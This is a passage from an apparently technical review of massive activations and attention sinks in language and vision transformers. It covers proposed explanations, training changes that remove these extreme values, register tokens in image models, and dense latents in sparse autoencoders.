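Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training produces extreme values at the first token because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. They suggest that delimiters also develop these values because they carry little meaning, so overwriting their hidden states with a constant loses little information.

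### The dispute over what triggers the amplifier

Mao, Chen and colleagues challenged part of this derivation in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They measured how closely SiLU approximates an identity function at the first token. For a perfect identity function, the cosine similarity and length ratio between inputs and outputs would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
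| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only LLaMA-2-7B comes close, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the details for that model. Mao and colleagues propose that a single entry of the block's input triggers the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is entry 894, which was 8.8 at the first token of one sample text, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. As this entry, x, grows, SiLU passes the neurons whose gate responds positively to it and pushes the others toward zero. Each remaining neuron multiplies two quantities proportional to x, so the output grows as x². One column of D accounts for almost all of the result.

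To test the idea, researchers fed the block random vectors. Moving the largest number into position 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into position 0 or 1742 did not. They found a corresponding entry in all six models, although in three of them it has to be strongly negative to have this effect.

A second test gives less support to the idea that a single entry controls the sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote entry 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Its share fell from 89% to about 46% when the entry was set to −7.5 or below, but stayed near 89% at every value from −2.5 upwards. That range includes the values found at ordinary tokens, which do not become sinks, so something else in the first token's hidden state must also contribute.

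*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates part of the amplification one step earlier. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm's learned weights enlarge the first token much more than the others, and the MLP block then produces most of the amplification. This is compatible with the original derivation, which folds those weights into the next matrix. The square also remains valid despite the criticism from Mao and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about how many input entries and neurons matter, and the answer seems to vary by model.

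### Normalisation turns different tokens into nearly the same vector

The next block does not receive the massive activations at full size, because RMSNorm rescales the hidden state first. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, of which two are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2. Its length is

√(2,600² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.2²) ≈ 3,002

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by √4,096 / 3,002, or about 0.021. The two large entries become about 55 and 32, and the others about 0.004. In an ordinary token whose entries are all about 0.2, each entry becomes about 1. The information that distinguishes the first token from other tokens is still in its hidden state, but the next block receives it at about 1/230 of the usual strength.

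The next block therefore receives almost identical inputs from two tokens with massive activations, even if one token's values are much smaller than the other's. The four largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They occur at two tokens, in the same two dimensions, so presumably the first pair belongs to one token and the second pair to the other. RMSNorm turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7.

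### How a constant vector becomes an attention sink

An attention head computes each token's key from its normalised hidden state, so a nearly constant state produces a nearly constant key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually vary in only one or two dimensions. A head can therefore learn queries that match this fixed key by default, regardless of the text, which makes the first token an attention sink. No sink forms in heads whose queries are no closer to the fixed key than to ordinary keys.

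This is useful because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A head cannot ignore ten tokens by giving them all the same low logit, since each would still receive 10% of the attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that logits are often negative for ordinary tokens but slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. Suppose the first of ten tokens has a logit of 2 and the other nine have −2. In a second case, one of those nine is relevant and has a logit of 5.

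| | Nothing relevant | One relevant token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First token (logit 2) | 86% | 5% |
| Relevant token (logit 5) | none present | 95% |
| Each other token (logit −2) | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The sink takes most of the attention until something better appears. What the head adds to the hidden state also depends on the tokens' value vectors, which it averages using the attention shares as weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues split this average in two. If C is the set of sink tokens, aᵢ the attention to token i and vᵢ its value vector, then

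output = Σ(i in C) aᵢvᵢ + Σ(i not in C) aᵢvᵢ

Both parts were computed in LLaMA2-7B for the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. The first part was nearly identical at every token and very similar across prompts, so the head was in effect adding a constant.

### Bias terms, or a way to do nothing

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that models use massive activations to build bias terms that the attention formula lacks. Two results support this. Replacing these activations with their averages did not harm the models, and a small GPT-2 trained with explicit biases in its attention heads did not develop massive activations.

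A related view is that sinks let a head do nothing. For this to work, the sink's value vector must be small, so that attending to it adds very little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Among the value vectors plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start token's the shortest, so the head adds little when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

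The two accounts differ in the size of the constant that the sink adds, which can vary from head to head. Neither constant is entirely fixed. In the example above, the sink's share falls from 86% to 5% when a relevant token appears, which reduces its contribution. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe sinks as a kind of gate that depends on the input.

Shi and colleagues argue that the constant's rigid direction makes attention less responsive to the text. They masked some of the entries that RMSNorm's weights enlarge most, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on a set of science questions. The gains are small, but they suggest that the sinks a model learns need not be the best ones.

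### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues suggest that deep models need idle heads because each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing makes their hidden states increasingly alike. One token influences another through paths across the layers, and each hop between tokens multiplies that influence by an attention share. If a sink leaves only a tenth of the attention for other tokens, a path with three such hops carries at most a thousandth of the original influence, ignoring any amplification by the layers themselves.

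The account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models the researchers trained themselves, sinks were almost absent when the training texts had 128 tokens and became common as the texts got longer.

They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token. But this comparison is weak evidence of over-mixing, because Gemma 7B can no longer predict text without its start token, so it may react abnormally to a changed word for other reasons.

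Another of their experiments shows that the sink depends more on the token's position than on its identity. They trained models with 120 million parameters, with and without a fixed start token. When a start token always came first in training, 91% of heads formed a sink on it. Removing that token after training left almost no sinks and raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Without a fixed start token in training, 65% of heads formed a sink on whichever token came first, and the loss was 2.70.

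Results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues complicate the prediction about text length. They varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
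| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

A longer maximum barely changed the share of heads with a sink, but excluding the early positions reduced it sharply. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby tokens by letting them put unneeded attention on the first token instead of on distant text. If over-mixing in long texts were the main cause, models trained only on late positions should have kept their sinks.

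However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured sinks on sequences of 64 tokens. The last two models in the table had never been trained to predict anything at such early positions, and they may still have had strong sinks at later positions. Measuring sinks at the positions that counted in training would help show whether they did.

### Compression of the hidden states

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect massive activations to another oddity. In the middle layers of many models, the hidden states of a text, taken together, appear to occupy very few directions. Let X be the matrix whose rows are these hidden states, and σ₁ its largest singular value, which measures how much of X lies along its most prominent direction. For any vector u of length one, σ₁² is at least ‖Xu‖². If u points along the first token's hidden state,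 this gives

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well they align with the first.

With the numbers from the normalisation example, M is about 9 million, while 99 ordinary tokens have a combined R of about 16,000. Even if α is zero, more than 99.8% of the matrix's squared size therefore lies along one direction.

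The researchers tested this in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first MLP block adds to the start token. The entropy of the hidden states, a measure of how many directions they occupy, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The share of attention heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. In two Pythia models, the extreme values, the compression and the sinks all appeared at around training step 1,000.

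Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models work in three phases. They mix information between tokens in roughly the first fifth of the layers, compress it without further mixing until about 85% of the way through, and then refine their predictions. There is good evidence that massive activations cause the measured compression. But the measure includes the first token, whose enormous hidden state is enough to make the whole matrix look compressed, even though the other tokens' hidden states could be as varied as before. Their theorem therefore does not show that the model condenses its information about the text.

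### Regulation of gradients during training

None of these accounts explains why the values are so large. If the massive activations in the normalisation example were 260 and 150 instead of 2,600 and 1,500, RMSNorm would still turn them into about 55 and 32, and the remaining entries would still be negligible, at about 0.04. The extra factor of ten therefore makes almost no difference to the next block's input.

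Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training. Training works backwards from the model's error and calculates, for each number in the network, how a small change would affect that error. These derivatives are called gradients. Attention shares determine how gradients flow back as well as how information flows forward. If gₜ is the gradient at a head's output for token t, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

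gradient at vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention from t to s. When thousands of later tokens attend to the first one, it collects gradients from all of them. The researchers measured gradients at the first token that were typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

A large hidden state reduces these gradients because RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by the hidden state's root mean square. In the normalisation example, the root mean square is about 47 for the first token and 0.2 for an ordinary one, so the first token's gradient shrinks about 235 times more. A massive activation would then keep training stable by damping the gradients.

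This account makes a testable prediction. If something else weakened the gradients, massive activations should shrink even though the sinks remain. Chen, Lin and Yao built such a damper, V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v̂ = v × ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale weakens their gradients most. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical gradient at the first token fell from 40 times the average of other early tokens to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank substantially and the attention sinks stayed.

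V-scale also changes the value vectors, which might have caused the result. The researchers therefore trained a control model that used the original value vectors in its predictions and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed purposes, because the researchers changed only the factor that matters in their account.

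A one-billion-parameter model with V-scale performed about as well as the standard version on common tests. It was better at finding one of several facts hidden in a long text, scoring 62.0% against the standard version's 48.3% at 8,192 tokens. The model's massive activations evidently did not have to be so large once it had another way to weaken the gradients.

The experiments cover only conventional Llama-like models, and the control was run at one size. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a consistent result for Pythia-410M, where gates on the attention output reduced both the gradients and the massive activations. But the gates also reduced the sinks, so this result can't distinguish the gradient account from the others. The results on text length are harder to reconcile with the gradient account. When only positions from 1,024 onwards counted, the measured sinks became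 rarer but the largest activation grew tenfold. Unmeasured sinks at later positions could again explain the discrepancy.

The gradient and bias accounts can both be true. A model may use a constant at the first token to control its attention heads, while gradients determine how large that constant becomes.

### How the values form during training

The gradient account explains why the values grow but not why they stop growing. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos studied what limits this growth by training small models and examining saved versions of the Pythia models from different stages of training.

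Which dimensions end up with massive activations depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had no dimension in common among their top three, so an extreme value in dimension 357 is normal in one of these models but would be an anomaly in another. In one run, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

Weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits the growth. The researchers took a model near its peak and continued training it with and without this rule. Without it, the typical size of activations kept rising. With it, the size fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. Across several settings, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ here is the strength of the decay, so quartering the decay would about double the peak. McClendon and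 colleagues explain this as a balance between the push from training and the pull of weight decay. If the push weakens as 1/m when the activation has size m, and the pull is λm, the two are equal when m is proportional to 1/√λ. However, they chose the 1/m to fit the data, so the formula is more a summary of the result than a prediction of it.

The larger experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suggests that, beyond a certain point, larger values do not help the model. Without weight decay, the largest activation in their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 34% and perplexity worsened slightly, from 10.1 to 10.4.

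McClendon and colleagues also confirmed that gradients shrink in proportion to the overall size of the first token's hidden state. No single dimension was special in producing this effect, and deleting the largest one in their small model changed the overall size by only about 5%. The hidden state becomes more concentrated in a few dimensions as training continues. In Pythia-410M, the top three dimensions' share of the squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. The researchers could not explain why some large dimensions persist while others fade.

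The surviving dimensions can partly compensate for one another's loss. At step 16,000, deleting any one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Testing such dimensions one at a time would therefore underestimate how much the sink depends on them.

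## Can a model be trained without them?

LLaMA2-7B stops working if researchers set four of its extreme activations to zero, but this doesn't show that every good language model must develop such values. During training, a network's weights adapt to whatever constants form, so the network can come to depend on something that a different design would never have produced. To find out whether good models must have extreme values, researchers have to change the design or the training, train a new model from scratch, and compare it with an ordinary one of the same size.

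One good model without massive activations would refute the claim that they are necessary. Failing to train one is much weaker evidence for the claim, because another design might have worked.

### Biases built into the attention heads

If models use massive activations to make up for missing bias terms, a model that already has those terms should not develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra key k′ and an extra value v′. Both are learned parameters that do not depend on the text:

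Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V ; v′ᵀ]

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The extra key works like one more token that every query can attend to. If a′ is the share of attention it receives, the head's output is

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + a′v′

A head that finds nothing relevant can put its attention on this extra slot instead of the first token.

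The researchers trained a standard GPT-2, one with a special sink token at the start of every text, and one with the explicit biases. All three performed equally well at the end of training, but only the model with biases had no massive activations.

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a less favourable result. In a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the biases again shrank the extreme values, but the model scored lower than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, throughout training. Attention also stayed concentrated, with much of it on the extra slot. In a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the biases did not shrink the extreme values.

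| LLaMA-1B version | Largest activation | Median | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Explicit biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Biases and variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each entry of the hidden state separately, and variance rescaling keeps the spread of the weights near a target during training. The model with biases alone has no massive activations under the usual criterion, because its peak of 1,512 is only about 490 times its median. This is an artefact of the criterion, since the peak itself grew slightly.

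In this model, attention went to the extra slot only from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the start token. Owen and colleagues do not explain why. Their result shows that explicit biases are not a general remedy. But massive activations are not always necessary, because in the same table the model with both biases and variance rescaling has none and is more accurate than the standard version.

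### Gates that let a head contribute nothing

Attention shares sum to one, so an ordinary head cannot simply switch itself off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that can do this:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of the head's attention, X is the current token's normalised hidden state, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1. When its value is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

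The researchers tried many versions of the gate in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. Each activation figure below is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
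| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for every entry of each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to close below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears only if each head has its own gate that can close in response to the current token. Gating the value vectors removed most of the extreme values but left nearly 30% of attention on the first token, so a model can have a sink without massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites the reverse case, from Kaul and colleagues, in which a modified softmax removed the sink but left the massive activations in place.

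Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the main result in a conventional 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Adding one gate per head, controlled by the current hidden state, cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. When the gates had fixed settings, 41.3% of heads still had a sink and the largest activation was 1,884. This supports the view that sinks serve as makeshift gates and are unnecessary when the model has real ones.

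Qiu and colleagues' gated model was also better than the original, and the extra parameters do not explain this. Adding four experts to the ungated model, which took twice as many parameters as the gate, lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the nonlinear step that the gate inserts between two linear ones. Normalising each head's output, without a gate, brought perplexity down to 5.847. The improvement therefore doesn't show that sinks or extreme values had been holding the model back.

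An experiment that strengthened the sink points the same way. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, reserved a few dimensions of the hidden state for the first token. At every layer they applied a fixed mask m of zeros and ones:

h ← m ⊙ h for the first token, h ← (1 − m) ⊙ h for all others

The first token is then easy for every head to recognise, and the model does not have to drown out the token's other dimensions with huge values. The researchers trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates. These are the results at the lowest of the three:

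| Model | Heads with a sink | Average accuracy on five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6% |
| Forced sink | 71.3% | 54.6% |

A model with almost no sinks and a model with more sinks than usual did equally well at all three learning rates. Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early is good for a model, but the most accurate of their three standard models had the fewest sinks, at 33.2% of heads.

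### Evidence from very small and very large models

Experiments with very small models can fail to show a gate's effect. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about one million parameters. Adding gates lowered the average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. That difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs, since three runs of the same ungated model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

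The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. A small, briefly trained model may therefore keep its sink because it has not yet learned to use the gates instead.

Rizwan and colleagues did find a large effect when they trained the model only on its final answer rather than on its prediction at every position. Attention to the first token fell to 4.9% and varied little between runs. Recall was about the same, 33.3% against 32.0%, although a model could score 25% just by repeating any candidate answer from the text. A sink may therefore depend on what a model is trained to predict as well as on how its attention works.

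Companies have also released large models with modified attention. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, have learnable sinks built into their attention, which are closely related to the explicit biases. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), GPT-OSS has neither massive activations nor attention sinks on real tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has weaker sinks than other models.

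GPT-OSS is good evidence that a large, capable model can work without massive activations. It doesn't show how much the learnable sinks help or hurt the model, because there is no otherwise identical GPT-OSS without them to compare it with.

GPT-OSS still has outliers too. Its "residual sinks" are fixed dimensions that stay large across inputs, much like outlier features. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that the model uses them to rescale its hidden states during normalisation, so they are not faults. Designers can remove one kind of extreme value and leave another that does a similar job.

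### Changes to normalisation and to the optimiser

An ordinary block can add an output of any size to the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried limiting that size in their 7-billion-parameter model with "sandwich" normalisation, which adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, before the learned weights rescale it, no entry of a normalised vector can exceed √4,096 = 64.

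| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalised on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives predict text at least as well as the standard model, and all still have attention sinks. Models can evidently mark the first token in some other way when they cannot give it enormous values. Whether peaks of 520 and 153 count as massive depends on the median, so only the version with a peak of 92 is certain to have no massive activations.

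This result does not carry over to every model with the same design. Owen and colleagues report that the Gemma 3 models, which also normalise both before and after each block, have activations too large for a common 16-bit number format, whose largest value is 65,504. An investigation found that the output normalisation itself produced the excessive values. The limit of 64 holds only before the learned weights are applied, and those weights can grow.

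Some changes that shrink extreme values also make the model worse. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8, the largest activation fell to 291 and only 4.1% of heads had a sink, but perplexity rose to 11.3. A smaller head has less room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys and to do everything else it does.

Researchers have also tried to prevent outliers so that models run more efficiently. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) used gates and a modified softmax, mainly for models that read a whole text at once. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) improved the softmax method and extended it to models that predict the next token.

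Another option is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Some researchers attribute the extreme values to optimisers that adapt the step size separately for each parameter, and Kaul and colleagues designed a variant called OrthoAdam in response. Outlier-safe pre-training, a 2025 method from Park, Lee and colleagues, also uses an optimiser chosen to avoid extreme values. The method is meant to make models robust to 4-bit quantization.

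Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that ordinary training choices strongly affect extreme activations. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848 while perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5, so larger activations are not a sign of a better model.

### A protected channel for the answer

Vemula tested a different explanation and reached the opposite conclusion, that massive activations are probably functional. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream holds intermediate results, and the model also reads its final prediction from it. If massive activations form only because these uses conflict, separating the uses should make the activations disappear.

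Vemula's design has two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream D, while they can only add to a protected stream C:

C(ℓ) = C(ℓ−1) + c(ℓ) P(D(ℓ))

Here c(ℓ) is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model predicts from C alone. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and measured two properties of the outliers. The outlier ratio compares the dimension with the largest average magnitude to the median dimension. Start-token concentration is that dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

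| Model with 290 million parameters | Outlier ratio | Start-token concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, with stronger pressure to write rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier appeared in the protected channel too. It was much smaller than the one in the standard model but more closely tied to the start token, and a stronger penalty on writing to the channel strengthened that tie. All four models had similar perplexities, between 55.4 and 57.7. Vemula concludes that a model rebuilds the outlier in whichever stream is used to compute its output.

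The experiment is evidence against the idea that a conflict between scratchpad and answer causes the outliers, but it is much weaker evidence that models need the outliers. It did not change the softmax or the normalisation, so the reasons other researchers have proposed for a sink still apply in full.

The protected channel is also a running sum of material from the scratch stream, and P starts out as an exact copy. The outlier in C is in dimension 22, the same dimension as the one in D, so the model may have copied it across and kept it because training didn't push the model to remove it, rather than rebuilt it because the answer requires it.

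In one counterexample from the table, normalising the queries and keys nearly removed the outlier from the start token without clearly raising perplexity. In the standard model, the outlier was about as large at every token as at the first, so it looks more like an outlier feature than a massive activation.

The models are also small and probably undertrained, since the larger one predicts text worse than the smaller one (a perplexity of about 56 against 41). Vemula trained each version only once, and Rizwan and colleagues' runs show how much a sink can vary by chance in small models, although their models were far smaller than Vemula's.

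### Image models and register tokens

Vision transformers are a second case, and here the extreme values cause problems that users can see. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in two widely used image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The activations appeared in fixed dimensions, as in language models, but at different patches in different images. A third model, MAE, had none, although one of its dimensions had large values at every token.

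CLIP depends on these values in the same way as LLaMA2-7B does. Setting the two largest to zero significantly lowered its accuracy at classifying images, while setting them to their means made almost no difference.

The same extreme values make the model's attention maps harder to interpret. Researchers often plot how much attention each patch receives to see which parts of an image the model relies on. Patches with extreme values receive a lot of attention whatever they depict, so they appear in these maps as bright spots unrelated to the objects in the picture.

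Darcet and colleagues described these artefacts in 2023 and, as a remedy, trained vision transformers with a few extra learnable tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the image. The attention maps became smooth, and the new version of DINOv2 did better on later tasks than the original. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the registers gather information about the whole image.

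Sun, Chen and colleagues tested that explanation. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, they found massive activations only in the third of its four registers, which also received most of the attention they measured. They then replaced every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information the registers could have gathered from the input image.

| DINOv2 with registers | Intact | Registers fixed to their means |
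| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Classification accuracy barely changed, so for this task the registers work as constants, much like the explicit biases in GPT-2. The result might not hold for tasks that need more detail, such as outlining objects. It also doesn't show what the artefact patches contain in models without registers.

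Registers move the massive activations off the image patches without eliminating them, which solves the users' problem and preserves the model's constant. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues argue in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) that this can be done without retraining. Peng and colleagues conclude from the work on registers that a constant token without content can absorb the sink and leave the model's representations intact. If so, even a finished model that depends on its extreme values may not need them where they cause trouble.

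## Are features that are almost always active faults of the measuring tool?

Researchers can observe massive activations directly in a model, but a latent exists only in the sparse autoencoder trained on the model's hidden states. An unusual latent may therefore reflect something unusual in the model or a flaw in the autoencoder. Researchers have mostly raised this doubt about dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

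### Why dense latents looked like errors

Ideally, a latent works like an entry in a book's index, pointing to a few pages. A latent active on 10% to 50% of tokens is like an entry that lists between a tenth and half of the pages, and the passages it picks out often have nothing obvious in common. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company's researchers had often assumed such features were noise.

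The usual training objective does little to prevent them, as Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), of Google DeepMind, explain in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. Many autoencoders limit L0, the number of latents active at a token. Averaged over all tokens,

average L0 = Σᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active. If 100 latents are each active on 1% of tokens, the sum is 1. If one latent is active on 50% of tokens and the other 99 on about 0.5% each, the sum is still 1. Training therefore lets a latent become dense whenever that improves the reconstruction.

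The number of dense latents also depends on the autoencoder's design. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared three designs: TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents at each token; JumpReLU, which keeps every latent above a learned threshold; and Gated, an older design. TopK and JumpReLU consistently produced more dense latents than Gated, although the share of dense latents fell close to zero when very few latents could be active at once.

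A few dense latents could also make a bad autoencoder look good. Rajamanoharan and colleagues imagine one in which most latents each mark a specific pair of neighbouring tokens, while a few dense latents do all the remaining reconstruction. Its average latent would be easy to interpret, but the dense latents responsible for most of the reconstruction would not be. They therefore weight each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent is active. In their own autoencoders, latents that were active more often tended to have lower scores.

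### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They trained a TopK autoencoder on hidden states from layer 25, the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace its dense latents span, which contains every direction that combinations of them can produce. They then removed the part of each hidden state that lay in this subspace and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. As a control, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents.

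Almost no dense latents formed after the dense subspace was removed, while the control still had many. This was true for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The training procedure did not produce dense latents again, even though the design, the size and the text were the same. Only the activations had changed, so the dense latents must come from the part that the researchers removed. The control shows that removing a different subspace does not have this effect. Dense latents are also not leftovers of unfinished training, because their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps and stayed steady as training continued.

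Dense latents probably account for more of the variation in the hidden states than an equal number of ordinary latents, so removing them changes the data more. A stricter control would remove ordinary directions that carry as much variation as the dense latents, which would test whether any equally large loss prevents dense latents from forming.

The test also concerns the subspace as a whole, not the individual latents. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. A dense latent that resists interpretation may therefore be an arbitrary direction in the subspace, even if the subspace matters to the model.

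### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents that point in nearly opposite directions and are active at different tokens. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues score latent i by comparing it with every other latent j:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)

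If both cosines are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern also held in GPT-2.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically why such pairs form. The analysis covers autoencoders whose latents cannot be negative and are penalised by the sum of their values (an L1 penalty). Suppose the model stores a quantity x along one direction, and the autoencoder has a constant bias b. To reconstruct x, the latents must supply the difference |x − b|. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the average penalty is smallest if b is the median of x.

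In a sentence of 20 tokens, for example, the median token position is 10.5, so the autoencoder needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for the ten later tokens and one for the ten earlier ones. Each is active on half the tokens. If a quantity is at its minimum on most tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough. This explains why the dense latents in Gemma are active on no more than about half of all tokens.

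Dorrell's result supports the view that dense latents reflect dense quantities in the model, but it also means that the autoencoder splits these quantities into pairs of latents. He notes that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced an autoencoder that allows this, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. It is not clearly a better tool, because *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, contrary to earlier results, it reconstructed language and image model activations less accurately than TopK.

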